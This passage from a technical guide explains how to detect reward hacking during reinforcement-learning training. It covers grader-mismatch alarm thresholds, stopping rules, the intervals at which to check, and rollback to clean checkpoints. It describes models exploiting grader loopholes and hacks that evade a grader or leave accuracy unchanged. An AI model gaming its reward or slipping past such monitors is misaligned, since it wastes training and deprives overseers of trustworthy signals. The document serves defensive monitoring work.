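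Mismatches are easier to score because they have only two outcomes, so only the two rates can be wrong. But settings may not carry over between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned CUSUM on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied the same settings to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 changes in behaviour for one and 1 of 18 for the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a change. A team should therefore remeasure the baseline for each model rather than copy a threshold from an earlier run.

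### Stopping after two declines in a row

Many teams stop a run when its held-out score keeps falling. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping after two consecutive declines. They prefer this rule to CUSUM because operators can easily understand it. In their simulation, healthy runs keep improving until the end.

A rule that stops a run after two declines in a row will soon stop a healthy run whose true score is flat. Three scores with independent noise are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and only one of those has two declines, so the chance of a false alarm in three checks is 1/6. Ten scores can come in 3,628,800 orders, of which only 822,041 never have two declines in a row. The rule therefore stops 77% of these runs within ten checks and 99.9% within 40. On average, the false alarm comes after about eight checks.

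Grading more responses doesn't reduce these false alarms, because the order of the scores is just as random when there is less noise. Reusing the same problems doesn't help either, because the model's responses still vary from check to check.

The rule works much better while the score is rising. If the true score rises by one standard error per check, the chance that three given scores fall in order is only 1.6%. But many healthy runs level off, and the rule then starts to stop them. It can also miss a real decline. If the true score falls by one standard error per check, three given scores fall in order only 54% of the time.

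The rule is unreliable because it compares each score only with the previous one and ignores the size of the change. A rule on the grader gap can compare every check with a known baseline. For example, a rule that requires at least 17 mismatches in each of two consecutive checks of 500 gives a false alarm in about 2.5% of honest runs with 40 independent checks. It detects a steady 3% hack rate within two checks 93% of the time. A rule that requires at least 22 mismatches in a single check does about as well by the second check and often raises the alarm at the first.

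The gap can also reveal hacking that leaves accuracy unchanged. If hacks replace responses that would have failed anyway, the strong grader's score stays the same while mismatches increase.

### Averaging neighbouring checks

Averaging several checks reduces noise but delays detection of a sudden change. If a team adds up the mismatches from the last three checks, the total for an honest model is 30 on average, and setting the alarm at 49 keeps the false-alarm rate over the run to about 3%.

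If a 3% hack rate begins just before the latest check, the expected total is 45, because two of the three checks came before it. The three-check total has a 29% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 76% for a single check with a threshold of 22. By the second check after the hack begins, both rules detect it about 94% of the time.

Averaging catches small, steady hacks more often than the single-check rule. With a 1% hack rate, once all three checks include the hack, the three-check total reaches 49 about 30% of the time, while the single-check rule raises an alarm in at least one of those checks only 14% of the time.

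### Confirming an alarm

An alarm doesn't have to stop the run. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists auditing and human review among the possible responses to an alarm in a deployed system. A training team can save the checkpoint that triggered the alarm and run a larger check on it before deciding whether to stop.

For example, the team could keep the sensitive threshold of 16 mismatches in 500 responses for regular checks. After an alarm, it grades 2,000 fresh responses from the same checkpoint and stops the run only if it finds at least 56 mismatches. An honest model triggers an alarm in 4.7% of regular checks and reaches 56 mismatches in 0.9% of follow-up tests. Over 40 regular checks, the chance of stopping an honest run is about 1.7%.

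| Rule | Honest run stopped within 40 checks | 3% hack rate, detected at first check | 1% hack rate, detected within three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 mismatches in one check | 85% | 98% | 81% |
| 22 mismatches in one check | 2.4% | 76% | 14% |
| 17 mismatches in two consecutive checks | 2.5% | 0% | 19% |
| 49 mismatches over three checks | about 3% | 29% | about 30% |
| 16 in one check, then 56 in 2,000 fresh responses | 1.7% | 98% | 67% |

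The two-stage rule keeps most of the power of the low threshold. An honest run triggers about 1.9 larger checks on average, adding about 3,800 responses to the 20,000 from regular checks. More stages may not help much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), Lorden proved in 1983 that tests with at most three stages can be asymptotically as efficient as tests updated after every observation.

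The second check needs new responses, because the 500 that triggered the alarm were singled out for their high count, which tends to overstate the true rate. It should also use new problems with the same loopholes, in case an unlucky set of problems caused the alarm.

A larger check also needs a more precise baseline. If the honest mismatch rate is 2.5% instead of 2%, an honest checkpoint has about a 21% chance of reaching 56 mismatches, so someone should read the mismatches before the team stops the run.

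## How often to check, and how to divide the compute

A check uses compute that could have gone into training. Checking rarely can also waste compute, because a team may have to discard every step the model trained after it started hacking. The best interval balances the compute used for checks against the compute lost in discarded steps.

### The interval formula

It is convenient to count every cost in training steps, so that a cost of 2 means as much compute as two steps. Suppose a check costs c, hacking starts with probability q at each step, and each step of undetected hacking costs d. Checking every T steps then costs c/T per step. Hacking is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 steps on average, and the expected loss per step is q·d·T/2:

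cost per step = c/T + q·d·T/2

The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(q·d))

If a check uses as much compute as two training steps, hacking starts once in 500 steps on average, and each step of undetected hacking wastes one step of compute, the best interval between checks is √2,000, or about 45 steps.

| Interval | Cost of checks, per step | Cost of undetected hacking, per step | Total |
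|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| 25 steps | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 45 steps | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| 100 steps | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 200 steps | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |

Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. If a grader makes each check use four times the compute, the interval only doubles, to 89 steps, and tenfold damage cuts it to 14. The total of checking compute and expected damage is also fairly flat around its minimum, rising by 25% when the interval is twice or half the best one, so a rough estimate of q is enough. A team that saw three onsets in 1,500 honest steps of earlier runs can use 1/500. Even if the true value is four times higher, the interval will be only twice as long as the best one.

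Computer engineers have used the same formula since 1974, when J. W. Young worked out how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine fails. In that problem, c is the time a save takes and 1/q is the average time between failures. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. If a system fails once an hour on average and takes a second to save, the best interval is 1.4 minutes.

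Factories face a closer version of the problem, because a machine that has drifted out of adjustment keeps running until someone inspects its output. According to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), Duncan introduced the first cost model for such inspections in 1956. Later models set the sample size, the interval between inspections and the alarm threshold together to minimise the expected cost per hour. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a book on inspecting equipment, also gives the standard result that a fault goes undetected for half an interval on average.

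### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that hacking is equally likely to start at any step, but some stages of a run are riskier than others. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* accounts for this by varying the number of checks per unit of time. With linear damage, this amounts to applying the formula separately at each stage. If q is 1/1,000 early in a run and 1/250 once the hard problems begin, the interval should shrink from 63 steps to 32. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also shortens the intervals over time for a broad class of failure distributions.

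The formula also assumes that every check detects the hack. If each check has power p and misses are independent, the average undetected time rises from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(c/(q·d·(1/p − 1/2)))

At a power of 76%, this gives an interval of 35 steps instead of 45, and at 50% it gives 26. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the general problem exactly, where inspections take time and can miss a failure. Checking more often doesn't help if the checks all miss for the same reason, such as a held-out set that doesn't contain the loophole.

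Linear damage is a fair assumption if the team returns to a clean checkpoint after an alarm, because it then loses every step taken since the hacking began. If the team continues training from the hacked model, late steps may do more harm than early ones. If damage grows with the square of the undetected time, the best interval is proportional to the cube root of the compute each check uses, so quadrupling that compute lengthens the interval by only 59%.

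The formula's most important omission is probably the time that a growing hack spends below the detectable rate. In the logistic growth model described earlier, a hack that starts at 0.1% of responses and grows at s = 0.05 takes about 69 steps to reach 3%. If the team has to discard those steps, the loss is 0.14 per step of training at q = 1/500, which is more than the formula's minimum of 0.089. Only a more sensitive check, not a more frequent one, reduces this loss.

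### A few large checks or many small ones

A team with a fixed number of strong labels can use them for a few large checks or many small ones. In the running example, the team grades 500 responses every 25 steps, an average of 20 per step. The table shows the average number of steps from the start of hacking to the alarm for four ways of using the same number of labels, assuming the hack rate jumps to a fixed level. Each rule has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 steps. The CUSUM's scores are designed for a rise from 2% to 5%, and its delays are approximate.

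| Design | 1% hack rate | 3% hack rate | 10% hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 responses every 100 steps, alarm at 58 mismatches | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 every 25 steps, alarm at 22 | 490 | 20 | 13 |
| 100 every 5 steps, alarm at 9 | over 1,000 | 77 | 3 |
| 100 every 5 steps, CUSUM | about 400 | about 25 | about 5 |

Small checks do badly if the team judges each one separately, unless the hack rate is high. Combining evidence across checks cuts the detection delay for a 3% hack rate from 77 steps to about 25. Large checks are best for small, steady hacks but waste time on obvious ones.

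Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, studied the same choice for factory measurements, with a fixed number of observations per hour. They concluded that it is best to take single observations and accumulate the evidence with a CUSUM or a similar moving average. Evaluating each sample separately worked best with larger samples but was inferior in almost every respect except simplicity. *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) repeats this advice for CUSUM.

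In the table, the check of 500 detects a 3% hack rate slightly faster than the CUSUM does. It was sized for a hack of about that rate, and all 500 responses come from the current model, while the small checks have to build up the same evidence over several intervals. Small checks are better when the size of the hack is unknown, but each one uses a fixed amount of compute to load the weights and start the software. If that amount equals half a step, 200 small checks use 100 steps' worth of compute before grading anything.

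A team can also use the result of each check to decide when to run the next one. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) proposes a method with two thresholds for the estimated probability that a change has happened. The method raises an alarm if the probability is above the upper threshold, and if it is below the lower one, skips observations until it rises again. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a rule of this type cut the observations taken before a change by more than half in one test, while its detection delay stayed within 10% of the best possible. In a training run, a team using such a rule would wait longer after a very clean check and check again soon after a suspicious one.

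### A cheap grader often or an accurate one rarely

Choosing a grader involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose an accurate grader makes no mistakes, so the only false flags come from the 2% of ordinary bugs. Another grader costs a quarter as much per response, catches 90% of hacks and flags 3% of everything else. The same money buys 500 cheap grades every 25 steps, 500 accurate ones every 100 steps, or 125 accurate ones every 25 steps.

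The next table applies these three plans to a hack that starts at 0.1% of responses and grows at s = 0.05. Steps are counted from that starting point, and the false-alarm rate stays below 5% over the run.

| Plan | Hack rate detectable with 80% power | Step when the hack reaches it | Average step of the alarm | Hack rate at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, 500 every 25 steps | 4.2% | 76 | 88 | 7.5% |
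| Accurate grader, 500 every 100 steps | 2.7% | 67 | 117 | 26% |
| Accurate grader, 125 every 25 steps | 7.1% | 87 | 99 | 12.5% |

The accurate grader can detect the hack while the model is hacking less often, but hacking increases so fast that this brings detection only 9 steps earlier. Checking every 100 steps instead of every 25 adds 37.5 steps to the average delay. With bad timing, the less frequent check happens at step 167, when the model hacks on 81% of its responses.

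When growth is slower, less frequent but more accurate checks work better. The time saved by detecting a lower rate is inversely proportional to the growth rate s, while the delay from a longer interval between checks doesn't depend on s. The first two plans are equally fast at about s = 0.012, and below that the plan with rarer, more accurate checks is faster.

These numbers hold only if the cheap grader keeps catching 90% of hacks. To find kinds of hacks it misses, a team can also run the accurate grader on a random subset of the responses, as in two-stage grading.

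Research on computer errors supports mixing quick and thorough checks. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) studies calculations that a fault can corrupt without stopping the program. A thorough test runs before each save, and quicker tests that miss some errors can run in between. If the thorough test takes as long as two steps, and four evenly spaced quick tests take 0.1 steps each and catch half of the errors, the paper's formulas give an overhead about 7% lower than with the thorough test alone. The formulas treat each miss as independent, which is optimistic for a grader that consistently misses the same kind of error.

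*Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) extends this to several kinds of quick test. It recommends the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to running time, where a test that catches a share r of errors has accuracy r/(2 − r). It also proves that tests with false alarms are of limited use. However, its model assumes that every alarm sends the program back to its last save. In a training run, an alarm from a quick grader can trigger a larger check instead, so false alarms waste much less compute.

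### EvalStop and the cost of long intervals

Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop, their two-decline stopping rule, in a simulated cluster with 64 GPUs and 200 training jobs. The rule keeps the best checkpoint from each job it stops. About 80% of the jobs were RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. The rest were shorter kinds of fine-tuning.

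The simulator generates each job's score from a formula. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then falls by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it keeps rising until the end, with some noise. Training loss falls and levels off in the same way in both groups, so you can't use it to tell them apart.

With an evaluation every 15% of the run, EvalStop detected 99.3% of the hacking jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were hacking. It reduced the average time to complete a job by 9.4%. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point saved far more time but also stopped all the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss caught only 38% of hacking jobs.

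The paper gives EvalStop's false-positive rate as 1.5% of healthy RLHF runs, but its counts imply that the denominator also includes the other kinds of job, none of which involve reward hacking. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate is about 2.3%, which is still low.

The savings depended strongly on how often the jobs were evaluated:

| Evaluation interval, share of the run | Planned compute saved | Reduction in average completion time |
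|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 11.6% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Long intervals fail because the peak comes late and the rule stops a run only after two declines. Suppose the score peaks 65% of the way through. With evaluations every 5%, the declines appear at 70% and 75%, and stopping there saves a quarter of the run. At 15% intervals, they appear at 75% and 90%, which saves a tenth. At 30% intervals, the first decline appears at 90%, and the run ends before a second.

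The 24.1% figure is too large to come from hacking runs alone. Even if the rule stopped every hacking job exactly at its peak, it would save 35% of the compute on about 60% of the jobs, or 21% of the total. Some of the savings must therefore come from stopping healthy runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no false-positive rate for that interval. This fits the known weakness of consecutive-decline rules, which raise more false alarms when checks are more frequent.

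Noise in the scores also reduced accuracy. The last column below gives the number of questions that, with one response per question, would produce this much noise at a score near 50%.

| Noise (standard deviation of a score) | Stopped jobs that were hacking | Hacking jobs stopped | Equivalent number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 2,500 |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 280 |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 100 |
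| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 39 |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 17 |

All of these results come from synthetic curves. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records, and they warn that correlated noise or occasional extreme values would probably cause more false alarms.

They also did not optimise the interval between evaluations for the time each one takes. An evaluation takes one, three or five minutes, depending on model size, and the average RLHF job lasts about 210 minutes. Evaluating a large model every 5% of such a job would make it nearly 50% longer. If the two-decline rule takes about one and a half intervals to react, the interval formula gives a best interval of 7% of the run for a one-minute evaluation, 13% for three minutes and 16% for five. Their default of 15% is therefore reasonable for the larger models, though the formula ignores the need to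 fit in two more evaluations before the run ends.

### What published runs disclose

In their ScaleRL runs, Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 steps. This averages 160 responses per training step. A standard training batch had 768, so the checks added about a fifth to the number of responses generated. The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues used only 12 responses per step for its checks, but three frontier models graded each one.

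The ScaleRL check is large because it is used to fit a smooth curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, not to test the grader. Its interval is still plausible. If generating responses takes half the compute of a step, a check takes about as much compute as 10 steps, and at q = 1/500 the formula gives an interval of 100 steps.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes much larger runs, which trained models of 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters to work as agents on coding and other tasks. Before training, another agent searched the environments for exploits, and the team closed loopholes until the agent found no more. During training, the team regularly audited the models' work offline for new exploits. The description of these audits gives neither an interval nor a sample size.

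As a second safeguard, a grading agent inside the training loop compared the responses to each problem for many of the coding tasks and set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout both runs. For the larger model, grading took 12.7% of the reinforcement learning compute, generating responses took 43.8%, and updating the weights took 43.5%.

The 2% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the same grader counted the hacks and determined the reward, so the model may have learned hacks that the grader doesn't recognise. With about 25,000 responses per step, the standard error would be only 0.09 percentage points if the grader examined them all, so sampling error isn't the difficulty. Checking a few hundred random responses with an independent grader would be more informative than grading more responses with the same one.

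An interval from one run may not suit another, partly because batch sizes differ. With a batch of 25,000 responses, a check of 500 takes about as much compute as 0.02 steps, and the formula gives an interval of four or five steps at q = 1/500. Larger batches may also change how much a hack grows per step, so a team should measure both q and s on its own training setup.

### Checking while the run continues

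The team can run a check without interrupting training by saving the model's weights and grading the saved copy on other machines. Suppose a check uses two steps' worth of compute but takes as long as ten steps, because a few responses are slow to finish. Pausing the run would use up ten steps' worth of compute per check, so the best interval would be 100 steps and the total overhead would be 0.20 steps' worth of compute per training step. Without a pause, the best interval stays at 45 steps, and the overhead is 0.089 plus another 0.02 because any hack goes unnoticed for ten more steps.

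The delay increases the total time lost but does not change the best interval. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves this for computer errors that are detected some time after they occur. Each error adds the same extra delay however often the program saves its state, so the delay drops out when we minimize the time lost.

Saxena and colleagues instead find that when the detection delay is long, the best interval is slightly longer than the delay. Their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a two-minute delay adds no lost work once the interval exceeds two minutes. In reality the delay still causes lost work, so the result by Aupy and colleagues is the better guide.

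Xiaomi's grading agent also ran alongside training, and its results could arrive late. If its output was unusable, the program kept the original reward. This fallback avoids some interruptions, but the larger run still had to restart after step 14 because the grader could not be reached over the network. With a separate held-out check, training can continue even when the check fails.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

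If a team returns to the last passing checkpoint after an alarm, it loses the whole interval rather than half of it. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues explain that this removes the factor of 2 from the formula, which becomes T = √(c/(q·d)). In the example, the best interval falls from 45 steps to 32.

Saving the weights more often than the team checks them can recover some of that loss. Aupy and colleagues recommend several saves per check when saving takes less compute than checking, as it usually does for language models. With a saved copy every five steps, three further checks can locate the onset within a 25-step interval by bisection. These checks use as much compute as 6 training steps and reduce the average number of steps discarded from 25 to about 15, a net gain of only 4 steps. With 100-step intervals, five checks use as much compute as 10 steps and reduce the average number discarded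 by about 48.

The number of saved copies to keep depends on the delay between an error and the alarm. Benoit, Herault and colleagues describe a scheme that deletes the oldest copy after a successful test and returns to it after a failed one, because the newest copy may already be corrupt. This works when the test is certain to find any error that has had time to show, but a model that hacks on 1% of its responses will often pass a held-out check.

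A formula by Aupy and colleagues gives an upper limit on the risk that every saved copy is already corrupt. If detection delays are exponentially distributed with an average of 80 steps and the team saves every 25 steps, the limit is 29% with five copies and 6% with ten. Keeping every copy is safest if storage allows. Grading needs only the weights, which take about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at the usual precision. Resuming training also requires the optimizer's state, which is several times larger, so the team can save it less often.

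After a restart, Xiaomi's system took about 1.8 times as long as usual to collect its first batch, which was skewed towards short responses because they finished first. The team filled the gap with stored responses from slow tasks. Recovery time hardly affects the interval. A formula by Saxena and colleagues that accounts for it gives 48 steps instead of 45 when recovery takes 20 steps. A check soon after a restart will measure mainly the easy problems unless it waits for all of its responses.

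### A full plan for the running example

The running example is a coding run of 1,000 steps with problems from 50 environments. Suppose each step trains on 256 responses, and that generating a held-out response and grading it with a strong grader takes about as much compute as generating and training on an ordinary one. A check of 500 responses then takes as much compute as about two training steps (500/256).

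The team holds out 3,500 problems, 70 from each environment. It leaves the training loopholes open in these problems and includes a good share that the model often fails. It sets aside 500 for the final checkpoint and uses the other 3,000 for all other checks.

**Baseline.** Before training, the model answers each of the 3,000 problems once. This estimates the honest mismatch rate to within about half a point.

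**Regular checks.** Every 25 steps, the model gives one response to each of 500 problems, ten from every environment. The formula gives an interval of 32 steps when an alarm means losing a whole interval of training. Checking every 25 steps instead raises the combined compute for checks and lost training by only about 3%, and leaves room for missed detections.

The large test suite runs only on responses that pass the weak grader, about 300 per check. Four times during the run, someone reads 60 random responses that passed both. If none of the 60 is a hack, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such responses are hacks.

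**Alarm rule.** When a check finds 16 or more mismatches, the team grades 2,000 responses to other problems from the pool and stops the run if at least 56 are mismatches. If any environment has three or more mismatches out of ten, the team grades 200 more responses from that environment and stops the run if at least 12 are mismatches. Someone reads the mismatches before the team stops the run.

The team saves the weights every five steps and the full training state every 25. It grades checkpoints on other machines while the run continues.

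| Part of the plan | Responses | Cost in training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,000 | 12 |
| 40 regular checks | 20,000 | 78 |
| Larger checks after false alarms (about 1.9) | 3,800 | 15 |
| Environment checks after false alarms (about 1.7) | 340 | 1 |
| Final checkpoint | 500 | 2 |
| Total | 27,640 | 108 |

In a run without any hacking, the plan uses about 11% as much compute as the training itself. If the 2% baseline is right, the pooled rule has a less than 2% chance of stopping such a run, and the environment rule raises that chance very little.

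Suppose a hack appears in 0.1% of responses and grows at s = 0.05. The regular check can detect it with 80% power about 58 steps later. The next check comes 12 or 13 steps after that on average, when about 3% of responses are hacks. If grading and the larger check take another ten steps, the run stops with the hack rate near 5%.

The team then closes the loophole and resumes from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier. With one such hack, the checks and the lost training together take up about a fifth of the run. Without checks, a hack that started at a random step would spoil half the training on average, and the team might not find out.

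The batch size is the first thing to change when adapting the plan. With 1,024 responses per step, the same check takes as much compute as half a step, and the 40 regular checks use 2% of the compute instead of 8%. The formula that assumes a whole interval is lost then gives an interval of 16 steps, so the team could check every 15 steps and still use less than half of the original 8% on regular checks.
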